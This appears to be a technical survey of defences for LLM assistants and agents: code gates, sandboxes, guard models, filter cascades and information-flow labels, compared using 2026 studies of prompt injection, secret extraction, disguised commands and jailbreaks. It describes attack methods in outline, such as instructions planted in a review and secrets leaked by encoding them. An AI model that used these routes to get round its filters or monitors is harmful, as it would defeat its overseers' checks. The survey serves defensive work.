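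According to Microsoft, developers can start without FIDES and switch it on later without changing their tools. This is evidence that retrofitting need not be difficult, but only for teams that already use this toolkit. Those teams must still label their sources, because FIDES treats any unlabelled source as trusted and public. A team that forgets to label incoming email gets no protection from malicious emails. Finding and labelling every source is most of the work, and it grows with each source the team adds.

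FIDES can also be too strict. Once an agent reads one untrusted message, everything it does for the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the message. An email assistant reads such messages all day, so it would keep asking for approval. A team that discovers this after launch may be tempted to turn off the checks.

Nobody seems to have measured how much work it takes to retrofit such an architecture. The five months Microsoft spent on EchoLeak are a poor estimate, because much of that time went into understanding the problem and Microsoft closed attack routes without rebuilding Copilot.

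### Why closing a channel may be enough

The repairs that Willison lists support a cheaper approach. Vendors dealt with most of those attacks by blocking the route through which data could leave, in products that people were already using. A new product can do the same before launch. If a company's assistant only answers questions about internal documents, its developers can display replies as plain text, without images or clickable links. Employees lose little, and an injected instruction cannot send the data out. CaMeL would add cost to such a product and wrongly block some actions, without preventing any more theft.

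Showing only plain text is also safer than filtering links, because a filter has to recognise every link format, while a plain-text display never turns a link into a request. If users need links, the model can return a document's number, and the application can build the link from the address in the company's own list. A list of permitted websites is weaker, as Microsoft found, because a permitted site may forward requests to other sites.

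Closing channels becomes harder as an agent gains tools. Willison notes that any tool able to make a web request can carry stolen data, whether it calls another program, loads an image or offers a link. He is particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets users connect tools from different makers to one assistant. A user might connect a mailbox and later a web browser, completing the dangerous combination without any developer's approval. Meta suggests labeling each tool with which of the three properties it adds, so that software can block the combination or ask for approval.

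A closed communication channel protects only against data theft. An attacker can still make an assistant give an employee false information, such as a supplier's new bank details. If the assistant can delete data or make payments, the attacker may be able to cause harm without extracting anything, so limits on those tools are as important as limits on communication.

Much therefore depends on whether the product will ever need all three properties, which a team can usually tell from its plans for the next year or two. Suppose a team is building an email assistant. The first version summarises the inbox as plain text, so it has no way to send data out. The second will write replies. If each user sends ten a day, the assistant can draft them and the user can be required to press "send", as Microsoft does with Copilot in Outlook. If the third version is meant to answer 500 customers a day without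 supervision, approvals won't work, and the team needs labels and policies before that version goes live. The team may also find that the task fits this design too poorly and that it should drop the feature.

The team doesn't have to build the third version's architecture at the start, but it can make that architecture easier to add later. It can store the origin of every email and document along with the text, and send all tool requests through one piece of code where it can later add checks. Both take little work in a new application. If the team skips them, it may later have to trace the origin of every text fragment in its archive and find every place where the model can start an action.

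## Experiments comparing written instructions with rules enforced in code

A rule such as "transfers above $500 are forbidden" can go into the system prompt, which takes a minute, or into the code that carries out an agent's tool requests. The second option is a code gate, a deterministic control that checks each request before it runs. Several experiments from 2026 measured how well the two approaches work, with seemingly conflicting results. In one, agents broke a policy in their prompt in about 15% of the cases designed to make them do so. In another, models were instructed to require approval for dangerous commands but let through about 90% or more of the disguised ones.

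### Guarding a secret in the system prompt

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested defences on a narrow task. They put three secrets, including a login token, into a model's system prompt and built an automated attacker, also a language model, to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round, then either reworked the ones that had come closest to succeeding or tried a new approach. The attacker and the target model both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off.

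Each reply received a severity score between 0 and 1, with 0.3 added for each secret it contained, 0.1 for the bot's name and 0.05 for each longer phrase from the system prompt. A score of 0.9 therefore usually meant that all three secrets had leaked. The attacker continued until it reached that score or completed 500 rounds.

| Defence | How it works | Round in which severity reached 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
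| Input screening | Code blocks known attack phrases, and a guard model checks the rest | 39 |
| Security rules | The system prompt forbids revealing credentials | 49 |
| Delimiters | Tags mark the user's message as data | 84 |
| Instruction hierarchy | The prompt ranks the developer's text above the user's | 247 |
| Sandwich | Security rules stand at both the start and the end of the prompt | 277 |
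| Output filter | Code blocks any reply that contains text from the system prompt | Not reached |
| All of these together | | Not reached |

The sandwich defence's worst score was only 0.05 after 25 rounds but had reached 0.95 by round 277. The five defences that failed all did so suddenly, after many rounds in which almost nothing leaked, so a short test can make a defence look much more effective than it is.

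The output filter and the full combination leaked nothing, even when Deep and colleagues ran each three more times for 500 rounds. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would be 30,000.

They also ran the full combination without the output filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, and the worst score was 0.10. Each of the remaining defences had allowed a worst score of at least 0.9 when used alone, so combining them helped a lot. A score of 0.10 is too low to include even one secret, so the stack protected the credentials throughout the run. But this was a single run, and the sandwich defence had also looked safe for more than 200 rounds.

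### Why a known secret is easy to filter for

A login token is unusually easy to filter out because the developer knows its exact characters in advance and no legitimate reply needs to contain them. The code only has to check each reply for a short list of strings, regardless of how the attacker got the model to reveal them.

Most harmful replies are harder to recognise. A customer's home address belongs in a reply to that customer but not to anyone else, so a filter would have to check who is asking. An invented company policy, like the one from Cursor's support bot, has no fixed wording that a developer could list.

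Even a known secret can get past the filter if the model encodes it or spells it out letter by letter, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Their scoring searched for the same exact strings as the filter, so both would have missed a disguised leak. The perfect record shows only that no secret appeared word for word. The experiment also did not measure how often the filter blocked legitimate replies. This filter looked for any text from the system prompt, so it might block a legitimate reply that repeated an ordinary instruction.

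Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, and they recommend its product in the paper. They also recommend a cheaper safeguard, keeping secrets out of the prompt. Ordinary code can hold the token and use it when a tool needs it, so the model never receives the token and cannot reveal it.

### An allow-list that existed only as text

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tested a rule about actions. They built TicketOracle, a concert website whose assistant answers questions by fetching data from web addresses. Outsiders could not reach the server's administration interface, but the assistant's tool ran on the same server and could. An attacker therefore had to persuade the assistant to fetch the interface's address.

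In four direct attacks, the attacker asked for this in the chat, with goals such as reading user records or deleting a user. The researchers tried each attack ten times on each of seven models. With an ordinary system prompt, every attempt succeeded on Llama 3.3 and none did on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. When the researchers added a list of permitted addresses to the prompt, with an instruction to refuse all others, no direct attack worked on any model.

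The indirect attack placed the instructions in a concert review that the assistant read when an ordinary user asked about the event. Five models resisted this attack with either prompt. The list reduced successful attacks on GPT-oss from five in ten to none, but those on Llama rose from six in ten to all ten.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the stricter prompt amplified the attack on Llama. But they had also added text to the review to get around the new list, so a better attack may explain the increase. The ten attempts also took place within one conversation, so they were not independent. Still, the list clearly failed to protect Llama.

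An allow-list is normally a deterministic control, but this one was only given to the model as text, and no code enforced it. The researchers recommend that the application itself build each address from an event's identifier. The model could then request information about a concert but could not choose where the request goes. They did not test this design, though it would take little code to implement. They also recommend requiring a login for the administration interface, which would have protected the user records regardless of which address the assistant fetched.

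### Stopping dangerous commands

An agent that runs commands on a computer can do more damage than a ticket assistant, and a forbidden command can take many forms. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a design in which the agent proposes an action, a gate with 17 rules checks it, a separate program carries it out and an auditor reviews the log. The operating system can add a sandbox that restricts where commands may write.

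The main test used 117 dangerous commands written in ways that could get past simple rules, for example by describing a protected file's location differently.

| Set-up | Commands that got through | Share of 117 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 115 | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full design without a sandbox | 36 | 30.8% |
| Full design with a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

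The simple gate stopped 64 commands. The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 that got past the rest of the design, a quarter of the total improvement. It caught these because it acts when a program tries to change a file, however the command refers to that file, whereas the gate has to detect the danger from the request alone.

The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves, but Jing also ran 94 of the commands. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, because these were not the five commands the model had predicted. One of them deleted a file on another drive, which the sandbox should have prevented. The sandbox still clearly made a difference. Of 88 commands tried both with and without it, 45 failed only with it.

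The full design wrongly blocked 6 of 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. The gate allowed all six, but the sandbox then refused them. According to Jing, this happened because the gate permitted work in a temporary folder that the sandbox did not let the agent change. A team could avoid some of these false blocks by giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of folders.

The gate uses no model tokens to judge a command. The hosted models that Jing tested for comparison cost an average of $0.22 per decision, and the most expensive cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest. For an agent that runs 200 commands a day, that average would come to $44 a day.

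### How badly did the written instruction do?

These hosted models had no gate or sandbox, but their system prompt required approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged the same 150 commands five times. Of the 59 disguised commands, Claude Opus 5 let through 53, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. Jing calls the comparison with the full design directional, because the full design was tested on a larger set of commands.

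The way Jing counted the answers is a bigger problem. When a model asked for approval, Jing counted the command as having got through, assuming that the agent would approve its own request. But the prompt had told the models to ask for approval. In an application where a person answers such requests, many of the answers counted as failures would have been correct behaviour.

However, the counting does not explain everything. GPT-6 Astra answered "execute" in 67.3% of its calls, but only 61 of the 150 commands fell outside the dangerous and disguised groups. Even if the model executed all 61 every time, it must also have executed about 45% of the dangerous and disguised commands without asking.

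Approvals can also fail after a person has given them. In an early version of Jing's design, an agent could get a harmless script approved and then change it before it ran, or use one approval twice. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the exact contents of the script and allowing it to be used only once. Anyone who approves an agent's actions, including Replit's customers, depends on the same two properties.

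### Instructions that prevented most violations

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found written instructions much more effective. It tested simple company policies, such as a $500 limit on transfers, a ban on entries dated more than 30 days in the past, and access only to the user's own records. Every violation used a permitted tool in a forbidden way, so blocking tools by name would not have helped.

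When the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, had not seen the policies, it broke a policy in 98.5% of the test cases meant to cause violations. Adding the policies to its prompt reduced this to 14.8%, preventing about 85% of the violations, but the agent also rejected 8.8% of legitimate requests. The starting figure is high by design, because these cases asked for actions that the agent could not know were forbidden. It doesn't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary use.

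The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, as a guard to judge the agent's tool calls. In each of ten rounds, another model wrote new requests intended to get past the guard, the agent proposed actions, and the researchers trained the guard on a balanced set of compliant and forbidden calls. The trained guard let through violations in 8.2% of cases and blocked 7.5% of legitimate requests.

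| Protection | Violations | Legitimate requests blocked or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Guard model before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Guard model after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Before training, the guard missed more violations than the agent committed when it had the policy in its prompt. Replacing the prompt policy with an untrained guard could therefore make a product less safe. The guard judged proposals from an agent that had not seen the policies. A real application would probably use both a prompt policy and a guard, and the two together might do better than either did alone.

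The trained guard also worked less well with tools from outside its training environment. In a small test with simulated tools, it missed only 2.2% of violations but blocked 47.8% of legitimate calls. That rate of false blocks is too high for commercial use, so a guard probably needs new training data for each new kind of product.

Ordinary code can check all ten types of policy in this study, and Shang and colleagues used such code to verify their training examples. They trained a guard anyway because many companies have their policies only as written text, which a guard can apply without anyone turning it into code. They accept that developers can use complete code checks directly where these exist, but they did not compare the guard with such checks. A code check for a $500 limit only compares two numbers, so it should not miss 8% of violations.

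### Why instructions look strong in one test and weak in another

Attackers' persistence explains part of the difference. The sandwich defence withstood about 2,760 messages before the secrets leaked. That is a very low failure rate per message, but one failure is enough to expose a login token. Shang and colleagues used a fixed set of requests in their final test, so nobody could refine an attack against the agent's instructions.

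Their test also favored written instructions. If a user asks for a $700 transfer and the prompt sets a $500 limit, the model only has to compare two numbers. By contrast, Jing's commands hid their effects, and TicketOracle's planted review reached the model in the middle of a harmless task.

The choice of what to count can matter just as much, as two studies using τ²-bench show. In this benchmark, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecom company under a written policy, and nobody attacks the agents. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that 66.3% of the changes an agent made to airline data broke the policy in its prompt, or 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the rule on customer confirmation. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) counted conversations instead, and found forbidden changes in only 28 of 1,390 (2.0%).

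The two studies used different models, and only Sankar and colleagues included the shop and the telecom company. They also counted conversations instead of individual changes, and left out missing confirmations because they could not check these afterwards. An agent that often forgets to ask before changing a booking would therefore score nearly perfectly by their method but very badly by the other study's.

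| Study | Source of the violation | What counted as a failure | Failures with instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep and colleagues | Attacker who adapts for up to 500 rounds | Severity of 0.9 at any point | All four prompt-based defences |
| Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian | Text planted in a review | Internal data in the reply | One model of seven |
| Jing | Disguised commands | Running the command or asking for approval | 53 to 59 of 59 |
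| Shang and colleagues | Requests for forbidden actions | A forbidden call in the test case | 14.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | The agent's own mistakes with airline customers | Each forbidden change | 66.3% |

How far a team can trust its prompt therefore depends on how much harm a failure could do. If one forbidden action in seven would only annoy someone, an instruction may be enough for a while. If a single forbidden action could empty an account, the average failure rate matters less than whether a determined person can eventually cause one.

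### A few checks can make an agent more useful

Limits on an agent usually make it less useful, but a check in code can also prevent mistakes that would have made the task fail. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four small checks for the airline in τ²-bench. The airline's tools carried out any correctly formatted request, even one the policy forbade. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

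With the checks in place, GPT-4o mini completed 42.0% of tasks, up from 29.6%. When a check blocked a forbidden cancellation, the booking stayed intact and the agent could try something else. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the researchers ran that test only once and treat the result as suggestive.

Nearly all the gain for GPT-4o mini came from one check, which tested whether the customer was entitled to cancel. It blocked 161 requests, all correctly. Another check was right only 5% of the times it fired. The added checks made little difference for the simulated shop, whose tools already enforced their own rules. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit from one well-chosen rule, and should examine each rule's accuracy separately.

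An agent also has to stop trying a call after the code blocks it. *AgentLTL* (2026) found that models repeated a blocked call less than 1.1% of the time when the rule concerned the order or number of actions. However, the warnings led two of the models to make about 6 to 10 extra tool calls.

### Rules in code can also be wrong

Writing every check by hand takes time, so Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written policies into rules. Of the candidate rules, 36.7% for the airline and 13.2% for the shop had structural defects that kept them from working. One policy required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have got past that step.

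The researchers used ordinary code to find such defects by comparing each rule with the descriptions of the available tools. They then replayed the remaining rules on recorded conversations. In an earlier trial, this replay exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in successful conversations. A team can test handwritten rules on its own logs in the same way.

The corrected rules reduced forbidden changes from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Each decision took microseconds. When Yu and colleagues had a language model check each change instead, the conversations took 74% longer on average.

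Even a correct rule may block legitimate tasks. On the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for CaMeL, the rules reduced attack success from 46.5% to zero, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. One rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or previously paid. If a user asked the agent to pay a bill from a new supplier, the rule blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill, and the rule could not distinguish a real bill from a forged one. In such a case, the gate could ask the user to confirm the new account.

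### What a formal proof guarantees

Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved that their gate, LeanGuard, allows an action only when the written rules permit it, whatever happened earlier in the conversation. Their policies for τ²-bench contain 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of code.

No forbidden call ran in the researchers' tests of LeanGuard, but that result follows from the design, so it is not an independent measurement. The result also depends on complete rules and accurate data from the application. The researchers drafted the rules with a language model's help and corrected them by hand. If they forgot a rule, the proof would not reveal the omission.

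On τ²-bench, agents completed 70.9% of tasks with LeanGuard and explanations of each refusal, and 72.7% without LeanGuard, a difference that could be due to chance. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in several industries, LeanGuard cut the success rate of attacks in the user's own request from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 53.1% to 12.5%.

Permissions caused most of that fall. The agents had permission to read data but not to change it, so they could not book a trip, make a trade or register a patient. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, agents completed 75.3% of those tasks with LeanGuard and 75.1% without it. The success rate of these direct attacks in telecom fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Read-only access is therefore a good first restriction for an assistant that looks things up, but it prevents a booking agent from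 doing its job.

LeanGuard checks tool calls, so it can do little about harmful text. In customer service and travel, attacks that did harm only through the reply succeeded in 30.2% of cases with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. The tests used cases from seven of DTap's 14 areas, including finance and medicine. Across these cases, 289 attacks succeeded despite the gate, but it did not let the agent change any data in any of them. The harm was in replies that, for example, misstated a bill or gave a manipulated diagnosis. Such a gate would also have let Cursor's invented policy through.

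Sankar and colleagues did not test the same rules in ordinary code, so we can't tell how much the proof itself added. The proof rules out some mistakes in the gate's logic. Jing's tests suggest that such mistakes are easy to miss, since they uncovered four programming errors that no design review had found. One error made the gate crash on certain requests, and because a crash counted as a refusal, this made the gate look strict. A proof of the decision logic might have prevented some of these errors, but so might a few more tests that try to run forbidden actions.

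### What each control buys for the effort

None of these studies recorded working hours, so the effort in this table is a rough estimate based on what the researchers built.

| Control | Likely effort | What it bought | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Minutes | About 85% fewer violations of simple policies | Persistent attackers and hidden instructions |
| Code gate for one tool | Hours | Most of a 12-point rise in completed tasks | Rules that depend on judgement |
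| Sandbox for commands | Days | Three-quarters of the attacks that got past the gate | Some legitimate work outside the permitted folders |
| Trained guard model | Weeks | 8.2% violations, against 14.8% with the policy in the prompt | New kinds of product |
| Formally proved rules | Weeks, with specialist skills | Certainty that the gate follows its written rules | Missing rules and harmful text |

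Instructions are worth writing first because they take almost no effort and prevent many ordinary mistakes. The next few hours are best spent writing a check in code for whichever action could do the most harm. At the online shop, the code would check that a refund goes to the buyer and stays under the limit. Such a check keeps working however many messages an attacker sends, and no instruction in these experiments did that reliably.

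Additional rules bring smaller gains, and each can block legitimate actions. A team should add them where it finds real violations in its logs or where a single mistake would do serious damage. For an agent that runs commands, a sandbox should come before a longer list of forbidden commands, because the same command can be written in too many ways to list.

A trained guard prevented fewer than seven additional violations per 100 attempts than the policy in the prompt did. That gain may justify weeks of work for a company with hundreds of written policies that nobody has time to turn into code. A small company with ten rules would do better to code them all. Formal proofs make most sense for rules that rarely change and protect something very valuable, such as large payments.

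This order assumes that the application has tools, since a chatbot that only writes text has no actions for a gate to check.

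## Experiments on stacking filters against harmful requests

A chatbot without tools can still do harm through its text, for example by encouraging self-harm or explaining how to make a weapon. Developers can't list every harmful wording in code, so they put filters around the model, often several at once. In recent experiments, one or two filters accounted for most of the attacks blocked, while the others stopped few additional attacks and refused many more harmless requests.

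### How misses and false blocks add up

Suppose two filters check every request, and either can block it. A harmful request gets through only if both miss it. If they miss harmful requests with probabilities p and q, and their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent (ρ = 0), 1% of harmful requests get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both. At a correlation of 1, the filters miss the same requests, so the second adds nothing.

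Adding filters can increase the share of harmless requests that are blocked. Five independent filters that each block 2% of harmless requests together block 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If all five blocked the same harmless requests, the total would stay at 2%. Overlap between filters therefore reduces false blocks, but it also reduces the number of attacks the filters catch together.

### Seven safeguards around one model

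Guides to securing language models often recommend stacking safeguards. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed's *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), nobody had measured whether the stacked safeguards miss the same attacks. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 that is fairly easy to manipulate, and tried to get it to answer 100 harmful requests, which security researchers call jailbreaking.

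Each harmful request was tested in three versions: as plain text, with a fixed string of odd characters attached, and as part of a fluent attack, for which a program searched for natural-sounding text to put around the request, taking the safeguard into account. The table shows the attack success rate for each version and the share of 100 harmless requests that got no answer. These harmless requests resembled the harmful ones, so ordinary customers would see fewer refusals than the table shows.

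| Safeguard | Plain | Fixed string | Fluent | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 32% | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model with 8 billion parameters | 0% | 0% | 3% | 26% |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the request | 3% | 5% | 65% | 20% |
| Filter for improbable text | 7% | 0% | 72% | 8% |
| Classifier reading the model's middle layer | 3% | 29% | 73% | 26% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 7% | 32% | 74% | 8% |
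| Classifier reading an early layer | 3% | 32% | 75% | 15% |
| System prompt that encourages refusals | 3% | 13% | 75% | 39% |

Only the guard model greatly reduced the success of the fluent attack. The filter for improbable text blocked every request with the fixed string but none of the fluent ones. A team that tested the filter only with the fixed string would have missed this weakness.

A separate language model graded each reply five times against a rubric, and the majority verdict was used. The model refused to judge 240 of 8,003 replies, and a second grader found that 167 of those were successful attacks. One researcher also labelled 618 replies, mostly difficult cases, without seeing the grades, and counted more successes than the graders had. The true success rates may therefore be a few points higher, but grading errors can't explain the difference between 74% and 3%.

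The guard model did much worse against a second attacker, a language model that read the replies and reworded its own requests. This attacker tried about 24 drafts per request, compared with 720 in the fluent attack. It succeeded 22% of the time without any safeguard and 19% of the time with the guard model. The system prompt that encouraged refusals, which had been useless against the fluent attack, cut the rate to 7%, the best result of any safeguard against this attacker. The best safeguard therefore depended on the attacker, since the guard model had done best against the fluent attack.

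### Do the safeguards miss the same attacks?

Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked each safeguard separately and compared which harmful requests succeeded. Among pairs without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. About 71% of the association between safeguards arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Two runs of the same attack against the unprotected model also had a correlation of 0.62, so the correlations between safeguards do not by themselves show that the safeguards share blind spots.

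These correlations can't be used in the formula for two filters, because the attacker wrote different text for each safeguard, while the formula applies only when both filters check the same text. When the researchers tested every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts, the guard model blocked 786. The filter for improbable text and the early-layer classifier blocked none, so they missed exactly the same prompts. This overlap doesn't measure how similar the two methods are, since it would occur with any two filters that block nothing.

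The researchers then attacked stacks of safeguards. Based on tests of each safeguard alone, they had expected a stack of six, without the guard model, to let through 47% of fluent attacks, but it let through 57%. The best of the six had let through 65% by itself, so the other five helped somewhat. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

The full stack, including the guard model, let through 2% of harmful requests, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, a difference that may be due to chance. But the share of harmless requests refused rose from 26% with the guard model alone to 83% with the full stack. The expected share from the separate tests was 60%, but the stack also refused 23 requests that no single safeguard had refused. Some safeguards change the prompt or reply that others check, so combining separate test results can make a stack look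 both safer and more useful than it is.

A more cautious main model also helps block attacks, but can be just as unhelpful. With Llama 2 in place of Vicuna, the fluent attack succeeded 15% of the time without safeguards and 1% with the guard model. But Llama 2 refused half of the harmless requests by itself, and all of them with the full stack. Both models are small and old, and the study covered only attacks in a single message, so its exact rates may not apply to current products.

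### Is a ready-made guard model still advanced?

For harmful content, these results support putting a guard model among the first safeguards. A public chatbot may need one at launch, while an internal assistant with a few dozen known users can probably wait. Rate limits are worth adding at the same time because they slow down attackers who have to try hundreds of prompts on the live product, though not those who can test prompts on a copy of the same open model.

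A ready-made guard model also takes much less work than most advanced safeguards. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including dedicated guard models and general-purpose models instructed to act as guards. None of the three works for a guard vendor. Qwen3Guard, a downloadable model, caught 94.9% of harmful requests and blocked none of 300 harmless ones. It took 0.19 seconds per request and cost about 13 cents per 1,000 requests.

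However, the test left out borderline requests, so a real product would probably see more errors. Even for clear-cut requests, zero false blocks in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. At 10,000 harmless requests a week, that could mean 100 false blocks.

Guard models also differ greatly. On the datasets in *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless ones. ShieldGemma missed about half of the harmful items, while WildGuard missed 10.9% but wrongly flagged 13.1% of harmless ones. General-purpose models missed 18.2% on average and wrongly flagged 32.9%. A developer who picks a guard by its maker's reputation could easily choose one that misses several times as many harmful items as another.

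Detecting jailbreaks is harder than recognising plainly harmful requests. Every dedicated jailbreak detector that Waibl and colleagues tested wrongly flagged more than 25% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the attacks but also flagged 81.9% of these harmless requests. GPT-5.4, used as a guard, caught 86.4% and wrongly flagged 12.5%. For prompt injection, the dedicated detector PIGuard caught 92.1% with only 0.3% false blocks, although the test used fixed examples that nobody was adapting to evade the detector.

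A ready-made filter for plainly harmful content is now almost as cheap and easy to add as a basic safeguard, but it is still less predictable than a login check. Reliable jailbreak detection is still an advanced safeguard. A team can add the filter early and leave custom training for later.

### What each part of MAS-Guard added

Filters can also check what agents read and what they send one another. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, combined three groups of checks, then switched them on and off to measure what each contributed:

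- Local checks use a language model to look for injections in user messages and tool results, and for sensitive actions that the user didn't ask for.
- Semantic checks use a model to compare messages between agents with a written description of each agent's role.
- Deterministic checks use code to enforce which agents may contact each other, in what format and with which capabilities.

The researchers ran six benchmarks with GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent's model.

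| Checks switched on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Deterministic | 26.4% |
| Semantic | 21.7% |
| Local | 7.8% |
| Local and deterministic | 7.7% |
| Local and semantic | 5.1% |
| All three | 4.8% |

The local checks blocked most of the attacks, and adding the semantic checks blocked more. Of the attacks that succeeded without protection, the local checks alone let through 29% and the semantic checks alone 80%. If their misses were independent, the two together would let through 23%, for an attack success rate of 6.2%. The measured rate was slightly lower, at 5.1%.

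Local and semantic checks complemented each other because they caught different kinds of attack. On a benchmark where retrieved documents contain puzzles that waste the model's computing time, local checks reduced attack success from 34.5% to zero, while semantic checks had no effect. On a benchmark where a compromised agent misleads the others, semantic checks halved attack success, while local checks barely changed it. On a third benchmark, which tests for leaks of private data, both helped, but they seemed to miss the same attacks more often than chance would predict. Together they let through 4.4% of attacks, compared with about 2.5% if their misses had been independent, though that gap is only about as large as the margin of error.

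The deterministic checks added little because most attacks used permitted routes, valid formats and available tools. Two of the six benchmarks also had only one agent, so they had no routes between agents to restrict. Kachuee and colleagues did not test access control, tool permissions or sandboxes, which they treat as separate protections that an application still needs. Their result therefore isn't evidence against the code gates that stopped forbidden actions in other experiments.

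MAS-Guard reduced the share of harmless work the agent completed only slightly, from 50.0% to 48.4%. AgentDoG, a trained guard model tested for comparison, cut it to 25.5% and still let through 13.0% of attacks. But some of MAS-Guard's success depends on how the researchers counted actions for which its local checks required a user's approval. No user was there to give it, so these actions did not run, though real users might have approved some of them. The semantic checks also had detailed policies, which on the data-leak benchmark listed exactly which fields each task could use. A team would have to write such policies itself.

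### What filters cost in usefulness and delay

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that a filter can't catch more attacks without losing usefulness or speed. They compared commercial and open filters by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a filter misses attacks and when it blocks harmless requests. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 0.994 on a set of advanced jailbreaks but only 0.112 on a collection of ordinary prompts, which means it blocked most of them. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety had the opposite problem, scoring 0.995 on the ordinary prompts and 0.010 on one set of attacks.

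The same trade-off appeared when the researchers changed only the instructions. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with a short moderation prompt and then with one that asked it to reason step by step. Its score on one set of jailbreaks rose from 0.778 to 0.895, but its score on harmless requests that sound alarming fell from 0.963 to 0.821. Each check also took about 1.9 seconds instead of 0.4.

But some improvements have only small drawbacks. A more detailed policy raised GPT-4o's score on the same jailbreaks from 0.819 to 0.909, while its score on the alarming-sounding requests fell only from 0.975 to 0.962. The check took about 0.4 seconds longer. A team should therefore try rewriting a guard's instructions before adding another guard. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, whose filter is among those they call balanced. Vendors have probably changed many of these products since 2025.

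A filter's position also affects how much useful work it blocks. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent acting in a physical environment completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a filter. When Llama Guard checked what the agent perceived, the agent completed 59.2%, with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. When a different guard checked the agent's plans, the agent completed 45.2%, with a false alarm rate of 26.8%.

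Guards that write out their reasoning are usually the slowest. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) introduces a guard that returns only a label, and finds it about 150 times faster than a reasoning guard and more accurate on text replies, though it flagged too many images. A team can also run a slow guard in the background, as OpenAI sometimes does with its Safety Reasoner, according to *Exstill* (2026). The customer then doesn't have to wait, but a harmful reply may go out before the guard has finished checking it.

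The team also has to decide what happens when a guard doesn't finish its check in time. If a check took longer than 45 seconds, MAS-Guard let the message or action through. That may be acceptable when the application is writing a joke, but not when it is making a payment.

### A cheap filter that escalates

A team can reduce both delay and false blocks by arranging filters in a cascade. A filter that needs little compute checks every request, and a stronger one checks only the requests that the first flags. The application blocks a request only if both filters flag it.

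Suppose the cheap filter misses 2% of harmful requests and flags 10% of good ones, while the stronger one misses 5% and flags 2%. If their errors are independent, the two arrangements lead to very different results:

| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed | Good requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either filter can block | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| Cascade | 6.9% | 0.2% |

A cascade, in which a lightweight filter passes only the requests it flags to a stronger one, suits a busy product where harmful requests are rare. However, any harmful request that the first filter misses never reaches the stronger one.

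Anthropic uses a cascade of filters to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first system, which filtered requests and replies separately, cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. That system added 23.7% to the computing required and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. The newer cascade adds about 1% to the computing required, and it refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic.

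*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of its cascade in which a small model checked every conversation and escalated about 10% to a stronger filter. The first check accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute, so the researchers replaced the small model with a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal activity the main model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites related work in which such a cascade kept most of the stronger filter's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

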